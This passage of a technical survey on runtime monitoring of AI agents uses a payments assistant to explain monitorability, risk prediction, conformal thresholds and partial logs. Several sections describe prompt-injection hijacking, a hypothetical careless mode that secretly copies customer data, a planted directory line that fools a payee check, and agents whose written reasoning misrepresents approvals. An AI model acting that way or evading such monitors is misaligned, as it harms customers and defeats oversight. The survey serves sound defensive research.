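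The condition can fail only when a requirement concerns something that the log doesn't record. That is the usual situation in the field from which the definition comes. *Monitoring Techniques for Safety Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, a summary of that research, describes monitors that must judge how the state of a vehicle or medical device evolves from its inputs and outputs alone. ⁠

An existing algorithm checks the condition in polynomial time, deciding whether the distance is 1 by solving one linear program for each state of the first chain. Kiefer and Sistla corrected the 2011 work's claim that no algorithm could decide monitorability for finite systems.

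They also show how to build the monitor. After each event, it updates the probability of the log so far under each chain, and after a fixed number of events it chooses the chain with the higher probability. No other monitor that reads the same number of events has a smaller sum of error rates. Reading *C* · log(1/ε) events is enough to bring both rates below ε, where *C* depends on the two chains and can be computed in polynomial time. Lowering ε from one in a thousand to one in a million at most doubles this number of events.

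Another version of the monitor has no fixed stopping time. On a bad run, it raises an alarm with probability 1, after a finite expected number of events. It raises false alarms on at most a fraction ε of good runs and monitors the rest forever without giving a verdict.

### Two hidden modes of the payments assistant

Suppose the assistant enters one of two modes at the start of each session and stays in it. In the careful mode it handles customer data properly, while in the careless mode it also copies the data to a server whose traffic the firm doesn't log. The firm wants to know which mode a session is in, but the log can provide only indirect evidence.

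Suppose the careful assistant verifies the recipient's account before 90% of payments and the careless one before 60%, and each payment is independent of the others. The monitor can then compare the probabilities by counting the payments the assistant has verified. It raises an alarm if the assistant has verified less than about 77% of payments.

| Payments observed | False alarms | Missed alarms |
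|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| 40 | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| 80 | 0.03% | 0.07% |

The distance between the modes is 1 because the share of verified payments converges to 90% in one and to 60% in the other. Fewer than 80 payments are enough to get both rates below 1%, although the general formula for the number of events gives more than 1,000.

The closer the modes are, the longer this takes. Kiefer and Sistla give an example in which one chain outputs *a* with probability ½ + δ and the other with probability ½ − δ. The number of observations the monitor needs grows with 1/δ², so it needs about a hundred times as many when the modes are ten times closer together. Both cases count as monitorable, but a session with only five payments would end long before the monitor had enough evidence.

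The order of events can distinguish two modes that have the same event frequencies. For example, both modes might verify half of all payments, with one verifying every second payment and the other tossing a coin for each one.

Now suppose the modes differ only in the first three steps. The careful assistant reads the firm's payment policy during those steps in 90% of sessions, and the careless one in 40%. From the fourth step on, both produce the same events with the same probabilities, whatever happened before. The distance is 0.5 after three steps and stays there, because each later event multiplies the sequence's probability by the same factor in both modes and leaves the ratio unchanged. Even after a million events, the false-alarm and missed-alarm rates add up to at least 50%.

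Kiefer and Sistla point out that this limit applies to a monitor that sees a single run. If several runs are known to come from the same chain, any difference in probabilities between the possible chains will eventually show. Suppose the assistant's mode depends on which version of the model the firm has installed, rather than on chance at the start of each session. The monitor can then count how often sessions begin with a look at the policy, and a few dozen sessions are enough to tell 90% from 40% easily. Whether a monitor can detect an unwanted mode can therefore depend on whether the mode is chosen anew each session or fixed for the whole deployment.

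### Deciding without any error

Sistla, Žefran and Feng also defined *strong monitorability*, which requires a single monitor whose error rates are both 0. This differs from the classical strong monitorability that Grosen and colleagues analyse.

The confirmation service is monitorable but not strongly monitorable. To catch sessions when the service is down, a monitor has to raise an alarm after some number of silent steps. A working service also has a small probability of staying silent that long, so the false-alarm rate can't be 0. *Selective Monitoring* (Grigore and Kiefer, 2018) gives an example with the same structure. With probability ½, a chain outputs *a* forever. Otherwise it outputs *a* or *b* with equal probability at each step. The first *b* shows that the chain is in the second case, but no finite number of *a*'s can rule that case out.

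Deciding strong monitorability is PSPACE-complete, even though it leaves no probabilities to estimate, while ordinary monitorability is decidable in polynomial time. A monitor that must never be wrong has to keep track of every state the chain could be in, and it can give a verdict only when all of these states lead to the same one. A chain with 40 states has about a trillion sets of states, and the algorithm for strong monitorability may have to search through them. The linear programs for ordinary monitorability avoid this search.

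In return, a monitor that makes no errors needs less information. It has to know which steps are possible in the model, but not how probable they are, so its verdicts remain correct if the service confirms payments with a probability of 5% instead of 10%. A monitor that tolerates small errors does depend on these probabilities. If it waits 66 steps before raising an alarm, it raises false alarms in under 0.1% of working sessions with the 10% service, but in 3.4% with the 5% service.

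If every event reveals the state of the chain, a monitor can reach a correct verdict with probability 1. Grigore and Kiefer show that in this case the monitor can also skip events that could not affect the verdict. In their experiments on 11 popular Java projects, skipping these events cut the number of observations by about half on average.

### Restarting an unknown agent

Even without a model of the agent, the firm can experiment with it. *Online Monitoring ω-Regular Properties in Unknown Markov Chains* (Esparza, Kiefer and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the agent is a finite Markov chain. The monitor doesn't know the number of states, the possible steps or their probabilities, but it sees the current state, so it can recognise one that the run has visited before. It can also restart the agent at any time.

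Their method covers all properties that a finite-state machine can express, including R1 to R4. If the property has a positive probability of holding, then with probability 1 the monitor restarts the agent only finitely many times, and the run after the last restart satisfies the property. The result doesn't contradict the theorem of Aceto and colleagues, because the monitor never reports that it has made its last restart and so gives no verdict on the run.

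R1 and R2 are simple. For R1, the monitor restarts the assistant after every unapproved payment. For R2, it stops the first run after one step, the second after two, and so on, until a run contains a report.

R3 is harder, but visible states help. The monitor looks for a group of states that the run has not left since entering and whose states it keeps revisiting, since this group might be the run's final component. If a payment is open in all of its states, the monitor restarts the assistant. In the chain where the bank always confirms at event 1,001, the assistant passes through a long series of new states, so the monitor keeps waiting.

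The method can be very slow. Esparza and colleagues describe a family of chains on which every monitor needs at least 2ⁿ steps on average before its last restart, where *n* measures the size of the chain. For *n* = 30, that is over a billion steps. Giving the monitor a description of the chain would not lower this bound, because runs take that long to reach a state that settles the question.

The simple monitor also restarts runs too early, because it treats the first repeated state as a sign that the run has reached a final component. If a run must pass through 20 successive states, each with an even chance of repeating before the run moves on, only about one run in a million will get past all 20 without a restart.

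A "bold" version aborts a run and restarts only after the run has visited every state in the suspicious group several times, and it requires more visits each time a new group appears. If a share *p* of runs satisfies the property, this monitor needs at most 1/(*p*(1 − ε)) restarts on average, where ε is the share of good runs that it may wrongly abort. On a model of the Bluetooth protocol with *p* = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, the bound is 10 restarts, and the monitor needed 6.6 on average over five trials. The number of steps can still grow exponentially with the size of the largest group of mutually reachable states, but not with the size of the whole chain.

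Esparza and Grande (2023), in *Black-Box Testing Liveness Properties of Partially Observable Stochastic Systems*, removed the need to see the states. Their tester uses restarts to find a run that violates a requirement. Suppose the assistant must eventually stop asking a customer for the same document. In a violating run, the assistant never stops asking. After the *n*th restart, the tester runs the assistant in blocks of 2*n* steps. At the end of each block, it restarts the assistant if the second half of the run so far contains no request. After the fourth restart, for example, it checks the last 4 of 8 steps and, if it finds a request there, later checks the last 8 of 16.

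This works because the second half of a run gets longer as the run grows. If the requests never stop, a finite chain becomes less and less likely to produce a second half without a request. If they do stop, the second half will eventually contain none. In practice, the tester stops after a fixed time and returns the current run as a suspected violation if the last restart was long ago. The chain must be finite, but the tester doesn't need to know a bound on its size.

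### A monitor that flips coins

A monitor can also make random choices. *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of Randomization in Finite State Monitors*, by Chadha, Sistla and Viswanathan, studies finite-memory monitors that flip coins while reading a run. The coin flips determine the probability that the monitor raises an alarm on a given run, even if the monitored system itself is not probabilistic.

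If false alarms are forbidden, a monitor that makes random choices can handle only safety properties that a finite-state machine can express, and a deterministic monitor can handle those too. The same is true if the monitor may raise false alarms and miss violations but must keep a fixed margin between the probability of an alarm on compliant runs and on violating runs.

A monitor that flips coins can handle more properties than one that doesn't if it must catch every violation with probability 1 but may raise false alarms with any probability below 1. It can then handle what Chadha and colleagues call "almost safety" properties, which are countable unions of safety properties, if a finite-state machine can express them. For example, the rule "the assistant makes only finitely many payments" is the union of "at most one payment", "at most two payments", and so on. No finite prefix can violate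 it. The monitor flips a coin at every payment and raises an alarm on heads. If the payments never stop, it raises an alarm with probability 1. If they stop after *k* payments, there is a 1 in 2ᵏ chance that it never raises a false alarm.

This satisfies the definition, but few firms would want such a monitor. After ten payments, the probability that it has raised a false alarm is 99.9%. A coin that comes up heads 1% of the time reduces this to about 10%, but after 1,000 payments a false alarm is again almost certain. No choice of coin avoids the problem. If an alarm is certain on a run with endless payments, then the probability of an alarm is at least 99% by some finite point in that run. The assistant could make no more payments after that point, in which case the run would comply with the rule and the alarm would be false.

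Even these monitors can't decide R3, because it isn't an almost safety property. Randomizing a monitor is therefore a poor substitute for knowledge of the agent.

### Do language-model agents meet the assumptions?

A language model generates each token based on its context, the text it has received and produced so far. The natural state of the agent is therefore its whole context. Because the context grows with every event, a state may never recur within a run. For example, if the assistant looks up the same invoice twice, the log contains the same event twice, but the second lookup happens in a new state.

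The restart method of Esparza and colleagues fails on an agent that never repeats a state. Their monitor restarts a run only after flagging it as suspect, and it flags a run only when states repeat. The assistant could therefore leave a payment unconfirmed forever without triggering a restart.

The number of contexts is finite because models have a maximum context length, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a maximum length of a million, there are about 10 to the power of 5,000,000 possible contexts. A guarantee is useless at that size if the resources it requires grow with the number of states. Esparza and Grande's method doesn't need to recognise states, but its guarantee also relies on a finite chain, and its running time depends on how long the chain takes to make progress.

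An engineer can describe the agent more coarsely, for example by recording only whether a payment is open and whether the customer has approved it. These states do recur, but the next event may depend on more than the current state. A customer's complaint from forty events ago could make the assistant more likely to skip verification. Extra hidden states can represent some of this memory, and researchers can estimate models with these states from recorded runs, but the estimated model may not be accurate.

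Requirements on logged events, such as R3, are still monitorable in principle when states don't recur, if somebody knows the distribution over runs. The argument that complete logs give a distance of 1 works for any fixed distribution, including one with infinitely many states. But the logarithmic bound on the waiting time no longer holds, and the monitor may need far more events.

The loss can be worse for hidden modes. Kiefer and Sistla prove that if two modes of a finite chain are distinguishable, then whatever the monitor has seen so far, the modes still differ by some fixed minimum in the probability of what comes next. A growing context can remove this minimum. Suppose the careful and careless assistants behave more and more alike as the shared conversation comes to dominate their contexts. The careful one verifies the *n*th payment with a probability of 50 + 30/*n* percent (80%, 65%,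 60% and so on), and the careless one with a probability of 50 − 30/*n* percent (20%, 35%, 40% and so on). The modes differ at every payment, but the distance between them never reaches 1, and the monitor's two error rates add up to at least 29% however long the session lasts.

The monitor also needs accurate probabilities, and these can change when developers update their models. Suppose a monitor is built to separate a 90% verification rate from a 60% one, but a new version of the careful assistant verifies only 75% of payments. Because this is below the monitor's threshold of 77%, the false alarm rate approaches 100% as the session goes on. After 80 payments, the monitor raises a false alarm in nearly two thirds of careful sessions, compared with 0.03% in the table. A firm would have to re-estimate the verification rates with every update.

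Users and web pages also make choices, and the distance between good and bad runs is undefined until someone fixes a scheduler, which specifies how those choices are made.

Restarting the assistant in a new session clears its context, but doesn't return the money or recall an email. If the assistant keeps notes between sessions, the new run also starts in a different state from the old one. The restart methods are therefore better suited to a sandbox, where the firm can reset the mailbox, the accounts and the notes along with the agent.

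## Can a monitor warn of a violation before it happens?

An alarm raised after an unapproved payment is too late to stop it. To warn earlier, a monitor has to estimate what the assistant will do next. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, van der Maas et al., 2026) defines *risk* as the probability, given the run so far, that a violation occurs within the next *h* steps, where *h* is called the horizon.

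Risk adds detail to the verdict "undecided". Two prefixes can both leave R1 undecided even though an unapproved payment is far more likely after one than the other. The definition suits R1 and R4, whose violations happen at a particular event, but not R3, which has no bad prefixes and therefore has a risk of 0 for every finite horizon.

### Computing the risk for R1

Suppose the payments assistant is in one of two hidden states, normal or hijacked. Before each event, instructions planted in outside text have a 2% chance of hijacking a normal assistant, and a hijacked assistant stays hijacked. The log shows only events, whose probabilities depend on the state. All the numbers are invented.

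| Event | Normal | Hijacked |
|---|---|---|
| Routine step, including approved payments | 90% | 40% |
| Balance check | 10% | 40% |
| Unapproved payment | 0% | 20% |

The monitor keeps a *belief*, which is a probability for each hidden state, and updates it after every event. Suppose the session starts in the normal state and the first event is a balance check. The probability that the assistant is hijacked and checks the balance is 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008. The probability that it is normal and checks the balance is 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.098. Given the balance check, the probability that it is hijacked is therefore 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.098), or about 7.5%.

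The monitor then calculates the risk of an unapproved payment over a horizon of three steps. A hijacked assistant avoids one with a probability of 0.8³, or 51.2%, so its risk is 48.8%. A normal assistant's risk is only 2.1%, because something would have to hijack it first. Weighting the two risks by the belief gives 0.075 × 48.8% + 0.925 × 2.1%, or about 5.6%.

| Latest event | Probability of hijacked state | Risk within 3 steps | Risk within 10 steps |
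|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0% | 2.1% | 12.0% |
| Balance check | 7.5% | 5.6% | 17.8% |
| Balance check | 29.3% | 15.8% | 34.6% |
| Routine step | 16.5% | 9.8% | 24.7% |

The risk can fall again, as it does after the routine step, whereas a verdict of "violated" is permanent. Without a horizon, the risk in this model would be 100% from the start, because every assistant that runs forever is eventually hijacked.

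If the firm sets the alarm at a three-step risk of 15%, the alarm goes off after the second balance check. In about five out of six such cases, no unapproved payment follows within three steps. Interrupting the agent may still be worthwhile. If an unapproved payment costs the firm 20 times as much as an interruption, interrupting saves money on average whenever the risk is above 5%.

### When some choices have no known probabilities

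The 2% in this example could be the product of a 10% chance of meeting a hostile page at any given step and a 20% chance that such a page takes over the assistant. The firm might measure the 20% in a sandbox, but attackers decide how often hostile pages appear.

If the 10% is unknown, the same log is compatible with very different risks. Suppose the monitor has seen two balance checks. The risk is 0 if there are no hostile pages. If there is a hostile page at every step, the probability of the hijacked state is 86% and the risk within three steps is 44%. A cautious monitor for a Markov decision process reports 44%, the highest risk under any scheduler. If the rest of the model is correct, this figure is never too low, but it can cause many unnecessary alarms.

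The worst case is easy to find here because more hostile pages always mean more risk. In general, each way of making the unknown choices leads to a different belief, and the monitor may have to track a huge number of them, more than a million for some models with 41 states. It can't drop the beliefs that look harmless, because a later event may turn one of them into the riskiest.

A faster method works without tracking beliefs. It makes one copy of the model for each event in the log, sends every path that contradicts the log back to the start, and then computes the highest probability of a violation under any scheduler. Its computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the model and the length of the log, but its memory use keeps growing with the log, which is a drawback in long sessions.

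### Learning a monitor and checking it

A firm can avoid calculating probabilities during the run by learning a small finite-state machine in advance and deploying it as the monitor. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) shows how to learn such a machine and prove that it is correct for a given model.

Their example is a car whose sensor can recognise a dry road but can't tell whether the car is on ice or has left the road. After the readings "dry, icy", the probability that the car has left the road is 10%. After "dry, icy, icy", it is 13/22, or about 59%. A machine that raises an alarm after two icy readings in a row is therefore correct for a threshold of 25% and logs of up to three readings.

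A learning algorithm finds such a machine by first querying the risk of individual logs and constructing a candidate. A verifier then searches all logs up to a fixed length for one that the candidate misclassifies. If it finds one, the learner uses it to improve the candidate, and the process repeats until the verifier finds no errors. Checking a candidate is coNP-complete, so the search is hard in the worst case, but the prototype produced monitors that are provably correct on 10²² different logs.

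Van der Maas and Junges judge whether a monitor is correct by the risk of a log. The monitor misses an alarm if it stays silent when that risk is above the threshold, whatever happens afterwards. A correct monitor can therefore still raise an alarm on a run that turns out to be compliant. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate.

Skurka and colleagues handle uncertain probabilities by learning a range for each transition probability from simulated runs. The monitor then reports the highest risk that any chain within these ranges allows. If the true chain lies within the ranges, the reported risk is never lower than the risk computed from the true chain. The method also searches for logs for which the highest and lowest possible risks are far apart, and collects more runs that resemble them.

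They tested this on simulated aircraft landings, robots avoiding each other and a game of snakes and ladders. In one of the robot tasks, a monitor with a single estimate for each probability underestimated the risk on almost half of the logs, while the monitor with ranges almost always overestimated it. But the guarantee requires the model to have the right states. When the researchers withheld some of the variables in snakes and ladders, the monitor with ranges also underestimated the risk on some logs. On the largest landing task that finished within the time limit, none of the methods came close to the ideal monitor.

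### ProbGuard

The states of a language-model agent are much harder to list than the squares of a board game. In *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026), an engineer reduces them to the answers to a few yes-or-no questions. One example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The questions are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for ten minutes. The answers give at most eight abstract states, and the engineer can exclude impossible combinations and transitions.

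ProbGuard then learns a Markov chain by counting how often one abstract state follows another. In the stove example, the robot turned the stove on in 31 of the 184 steps that began with the stove off and the robot in the kitchen, which gives a probability of about 17%. To avoid treating rare transitions as impossible, ProbGuard adds 1 to the count of every transition that the engineer hasn't excluded. For example, if a state has two possible successors and the robot moved to the same one all eight times, the other gets a probability of 1/10.

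During a run, ProbGuard works out the current abstract state and looks up the probability that the run will stay safe from there. If that probability is below a threshold θ, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. For rules with deadlines, it combines the chain with a countdown, much like the twelve-state machine for R4.

#### What the statistical bound covers

The method comes with a "probably approximately correct" bound. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training runs, the learned chain's probability of staying safe differs from the true chain's by at most ε. The bound holds because enough visits to each state make all the learned transition probabilities accurate, and a number called the conditioning number limits how much the remaining errors can grow when the monitor looks far ahead.

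Small errors in estimated transition probabilities can cause large errors in the predicted probability of a violation. Suppose that at each step a car has a 1 in 100,000 chance of crashing, the same chance of reaching safety, and otherwise stays in its current state. The probability that it eventually crashes is 50%. If the estimated chance of crashing at each step is too high by 1 in 100,000, the calculated probability rises to 67%. In the driving models of Wang and colleagues, the conditioning number is between 10 million and 100 million, so the full bound would require an impractical number of runs.

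For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the household models need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. For driving, the researchers drop the added counts and accept a weaker guarantee, which covers only the property they are checking and needs 185 to 1,016 runs. Their experiments used 30 runs per task or scenario, so the bound doesn't certify any of the monitors they tested.

#### Results

The household agent used GPT-4o-mini on tasks from SafeAgentBench, a benchmark for the safety of household robots.

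| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Add a warning, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at θ = 0.9 prevents 38 unsafe runs per hundred, but it also prevents 49 tasks from being completed. Adding a warning gives a much better trade-off, at least for an agent that responds to warnings. An agent controlled by planted instructions might ignore the warning.

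The driving tests used Apollo, a driving system that contains no language model. ProbGuard gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios, up to 38.66 seconds ahead. That figure comes from θ = 0.7, at which the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run, so early warnings are to be expected. At θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms and its longest warning was 15.84 seconds, but two of the seven warnings came less than half a second before the violation.

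#### What the bound leaves out

The bound compares the learned chain with a "true" chain on the same abstract states. Such a chain exists only if the current answers to the engineer's questions contain everything relevant to what happens next. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound doesn't cover errors from a poor choice of questions.

Suppose the monitor tracks only whether the payments assistant has an outside web page open and whether the customer has approved a payment. If 10% of pages are hostile, and 20% of those but none of the others lead to an unapproved payment, the chain assigns a 2% risk to every open page. The actual risk is 20% for hostile pages and 0% for the others. More training runs make the 2% estimate more precise, but they don't help the monitor distinguish hostile pages from the others.

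The training runs may also miss some behaviour. If a kind of attack occurs in 1% of sessions, there is a 74% chance that 30 training runs contain no example of it. The added counts give some probability to unseen transitions between known states, but they can't represent a distinction that none of the questions captures. The bound also doesn't apply to a new version of the agent, or to an agent whose behaviour changes because the monitor has added a warning to its prompt.

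*DreamGuard* (2026) replaces hand-written questions with a neural network that learns its own summary of the run and predicts how a proposed action would change that summary. The engineer no longer has to choose the questions, but it is harder to see which distinctions the model has missed.

A monitor could also use a language model to predict what is likely to happen. Ferrando proposes that language models suggest continuations of a run for a formal monitor to check. The monitor falls back on the classical verdicts if the suggestions are unreliable, which may often be the case. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) contains 1,000 runs in which harmless-looking steps prepare for an unethical act, and shows language models only the steps before the act. The models struggled to recognise the risk early, and did worse when they reasoned before answering.

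### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past runs to choose an alarm threshold for any score that is supposed to rise before a violation. The resulting limit on false alarms doesn't depend on the quality of the score, so the score can come from a poor model.

The method assumes that the past runs and the new run are *exchangeable*, which *WATCH* (2025) defines as having a joint probability distribution that stays the same however the runs are reordered. Independent runs from the same distribution are exchangeable, but runs from before and after a software update generally aren't, because their order carries information.

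Suppose the firm has recorded 99 compliant runs and wants an alarm on at most 5% of compliant runs in future. It proceeds as follows:

1. For each recorded run, it notes the highest score that the run reached at any point.
2. It sorts these 99 numbers from lowest to highest.
3. It computes (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.05) = 95 and takes the 95th number as the threshold.
4. During a new run, the monitor raises an alarm as soon as the score exceeds the threshold.

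If the new run is compliant, then by exchangeability its highest score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the runs (ignoring ties). That score exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5%. The 5% applies to the whole run, even though the monitor checks the score after every event, because the calculation uses each run's highest score.

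The firm needs at least 19 compliant runs for a 5% limit and at least 999 for a 0.1% limit. With fewer runs, the formula gives a position past the end of the list, so the monitor can never raise an alarm.

This calculation limits false alarms but not missed violations. If the score were random noise, the false-alarm rate would still be at most 5%, and the monitor would miss about 95% of violations. The firm can limit missed violations in the same way by calibrating on violating runs, but these may be scarce. If one run in a thousand breaks R1, it takes about 19,000 runs to collect 19 violations.

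#### A test on aircraft and cars

*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) uses the method to decide when a monitor can give the all-clear. A simulated F-16 had to stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. A neural network predicted its altitude, and the researchers compared the predicted safety margin with the actual one in 5,680 calibration runs. They took the 5,397th smallest error as their allowance *C*, since 5,681 × 0.95 rounds up to 5,397. The monitor gives the all-clear if the predicted margin is greater than *C*.

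In four of 100 new runs, the prediction was too optimistic by more than *C*, and no aircraft that got the all-clear went below 750 metres. In a driving simulator, the errors stayed within the allowance in 95 of 100 runs for each of two controllers. Both results are close to the 95% that the theory guarantees.

The guarantee is that, on average over calibration sets and new runs, at most 5% of all runs get an all-clear and then violate the requirement. If only 10% of runs get an all-clear, up to half of those could violate the requirement without breaking the guarantee.

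#### A test on language-model agents

In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to predict whether an agent's run would soon end in failure. They set the alarm threshold with the same calculation, aiming for false alarms on at most 10% of successful runs. For τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, they calibrated on 718 successful runs, so the threshold was just above the 648th-lowest of those runs' highest scores.

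The monitors caught between 86% and nearly 100% of failed runs on this benchmark, depending on the horizon. The false-alarm rate was between 10.8% and 13.1%, somewhat above the target. This doesn't refute the theory, which allows some calibration sets to produce rates above the target by chance. With samples of this size, even 13.1% is only about two standard deviations too high. On WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, the false-alarm rate stayed below 10%, but the monitor with a three-step horizon caught only about half of the failures.

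Huang and colleagues predict whether a task will fail, but a successful task can still break a rule. They checked 265 successful retail runs against five rules and found violations in 21 of the runs. One of the rules was that a refund must go to the original payment method or the customer's gift card. A firm that wants warnings about R1 would have to train the score on unapproved payments instead of failed tasks.

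#### When new runs differ from old ones

The test runs also used the same tasks and agents as the training runs, which makes exchangeability plausible. It is less plausible for a deployed agent, because attackers invent new tricks, developers update the model, and a monitor that interrupts runs changes the data that the firm collects. Any of these changes can make the real false-alarm rate differ from the calculated one.

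A firm can look for such changes by tracking where each new score ranks among the earlier ones. If the runs are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, so a long series of unusually high ranks suggests that something has changed. But *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs drastic changes that leave the ranks evenly distributed, even when the scores are computed with perfect knowledge of the original distribution. Ranks that look normal therefore don't prove that the calibration still applies.

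Some versions of conformal prediction still provide guarantees when the data distribution changes. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) compares two of them on simulated vehicles. Robust conformal prediction keeps its guarantee if the new distribution is within a known distance of the old one, but a payments firm can't know in advance how much the next attack will differ from the last. Adaptive conformal prediction handles any change by adjusting the threshold as the outcomes of earlier predictions come in. It guarantees only the long-run average error rate, so most of its errors could fall in the first days of a new attack.

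## What if the monitor sees only part of the run, or misreads it?

The guarantees for R1 to R4 assume that the log contains every event the rules mention, but real logs are missing some events. R5 also depends on what an email means, and a model that judges meaning will sometimes be wrong.

### When two different runs look the same

Suppose the firm's log records payments and approvals, but not who gave each approval. In one run, the customer approves a payment. In another, a sub-agent approves it, which the firm does not allow. Both runs produce the same log, so a monitor must either raise a false alarm in the first or miss the violation in the second.

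*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) shows that, in general, a monitor can exactly answer a question about the prefix if and only if any two prefixes that look the same to it have the same correct answer. The monitor gives the same answer for prefixes that look the same, so if their correct answers differ, it must be wrong about at least one. Conversely, if prefixes that look the same always have the same correct answer, the monitor can return that answer.

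The condition covers only the prefixes that can occur. If the approval software accepts clicks only from the logged-in customer, the run with the sub-agent is impossible, and the same log is enough for R1. The monitor doesn't need to see the customer's password either. A yes-or-no flag from a trusted approval service is enough if it is tied to a particular payment. Otherwise, approval of a small invoice could be used for a large transfer.

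Leaving out events that seem irrelevant can also cause errors. Suppose the monitor for R4 doesn't receive mailbox searches. The assistant pays at event 6, runs five searches, and gets the confirmation at event 19. That is 13 steps after the payment, so the run breaks R4. The monitor counts only eight steps and reports no violation. It can't distinguish this run from a compliant one with no searches and a confirmation at event 14.

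A cautious gate could block every payment whose approver is unknown, but this would stop the customer's payment as well as the sub-agent's. Ferrando points out that such caution doesn't help the gate tell the two apart. If the two kinds of run produce the same observations at different frequencies, a monitor can still do better than guessing, but the total variation distance between the two distributions of observations limits how much better.

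### What recorded agent runs leave out

The AgentDojo study by Kekatos and colleagues, whose banking results appear in the first section, shows how much this matters in practice. Their full sample contained the 123 benign runs and 6,680 runs of GPT-4o under attack, 1,931 of which were successful attacks. They also used 483 attacks from STAC, a benchmark in which each tool call looks harmless on its own but the sequence does damage.

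Each of the five rules requires an approval, consent or confirmation before a risky type of action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device's settings. The monitors flagged 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks and 71.8% of the STAC attacks, but also 29.3% of the benign runs. In about half of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the first alarm came before the final harmful call, and in another 18% it came at that call.

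The false alarms come from the lack of approvals in the AgentDojo logs. The benchmark is designed with only one user message per run, at the start, so the user never has a chance to approve anything the agent proposes. A list of forbidden keywords would therefore work just as well on these logs as the five rules. The monitoring software didn't cause the false alarms. On STAC, three monitoring programs, including an existing runtime-verification program called MonPoly, flagged exactly the same 347 attacks.

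Logs from other benchmarks can contain approvals. In τ-bench, where agents handle customer-service requests and must ask before changing anything, 52.5% of 1,980 runs include the user's permission before such a change, compared with 0.6% in STAC. But τ-bench contains no attacks, so it can't measure how many attacks a monitor would catch. The attack benchmarks also lack timestamps, so they can't test a rule with a ten-minute deadline.

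#### Tracing where a payee came from

The AgentDojo logs do preserve one useful piece of history, which is where the payee's account number appeared before the payment. Kekatos and colleagues describe two runs in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. The payee's account number appears in the transaction history in the legitimate run, but only in the text of an email in the attacked run. A monitor that sees only the types of the three calls can't distinguish these runs.

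A narrower rule flags a payment only if the payee has not appeared earlier in account data as a sender or recipient. On the banking tasks, it flagged 24% of benign runs, compared with 44% for the general payment rule alone. Detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The benign percentages come from only 25 GPT-4o runs, but the narrower rule also removed 75 alarms across 700 benign runs from all the models in the benchmark.

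An attacker can write into the history that the monitor relies on. The researchers added one line, formatted like a directory entry for the attacker's account, to each flagged run. The monitor then accepted the payee in 94% of the 403 flagged banking runs. A similar rule for email recipients failed in 99% of 203 runs.

The fix was to trust a payee only if it appears in the answer to a lookup that the agent itself made. None of the planted lines got past the new check, and neither detection nor the number of benign alarms changed. The vulnerable and fixed rules give identical results on logs without planted lines, so an evaluation without an attacker would have missed the difference. The fix still fails if the attacker controls the database that answers the lookup.

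To make such rules testable, Kekatos and colleagues propose that every logged event have twelve fields, including the time, the data source, an approval identifier and a label for how much the source can be trusted.

### What the agent's reasoning adds

A log of actions may not show why the assistant acted. For example, the assistant might pay a new supplier because the customer asked it to or because it read an instruction on a web page. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and Korbak and colleagues recommend monitoring this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, alongside other safety methods. In terms of Ferrando's condition, two runs that would otherwise look the same can look different when the monitor also sees the reasoning.

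However, this evidence comes from the agent being monitored, unlike a bank's confirmation. The assistant may write that the customer has approved a payment when the customer hasn't, so a monitor for R1 still needs the approval itself. Reasoning that contains nothing suspicious is also weak evidence of compliance, since the agent may not have written down everything that influenced it.

The value of this evidence can change from one model to the next. The UK AI Security Institute tracks the properties that let a monitor catch agents when they misbehave. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of these properties are weakening in the institute's tests of unreleased frontier models, some faster than it expected. A firm that relies on its assistant's reasoning should therefore retest the monitor whenever it changes the model.

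### False blocks and misses

Monitoring R5 requires someone or something to read the emails, so better logs alone are not enough. Kekatos and colleagues applied their five rules to R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records in which much of the harm lies in what a text says. The monitors flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe records, and they also flagged 16.3% of the safe ones.

Suppose a judge scores each outgoing email on how likely it is to disclose personal data to an outsider, and a gate blocks every email that scores at or above a threshold. A *false block* stops a compliant email, and a *miss* lets a violating one through. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false blocks.

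*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies a classical theorem by Neyman and Pearson to such gates. An observation's *likelihood ratio* is its probability among violating actions divided by its probability among compliant ones. For any miss rate the firm will tolerate, a gate makes the fewest false blocks by blocking the observations with the highest ratios first. The *frontier* is the curve showing the lowest possible false-block rate at each miss rate.

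For example, the deliberately poor monitor from the first section sees only the number of attached files. Several files occur in 50% of violating emails and 10% of compliant ones, so the ratio is 5. The ratio is 1.5 for one file and about 0.29 for none. Blocking emails with several files therefore catches five percentage points of violating emails for each percentage point of compliant emails it blocks, more than blocking either other group would. The next best group to block is emails with one file.

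| Emails blocked | False blocks | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| Those with several files | 10% | 50% |
| Those with at least one file | 30% | 20% |
| Those with files, and a random three quarters of the rest | 82.5% | 5% |
| All | 100% | 0% |

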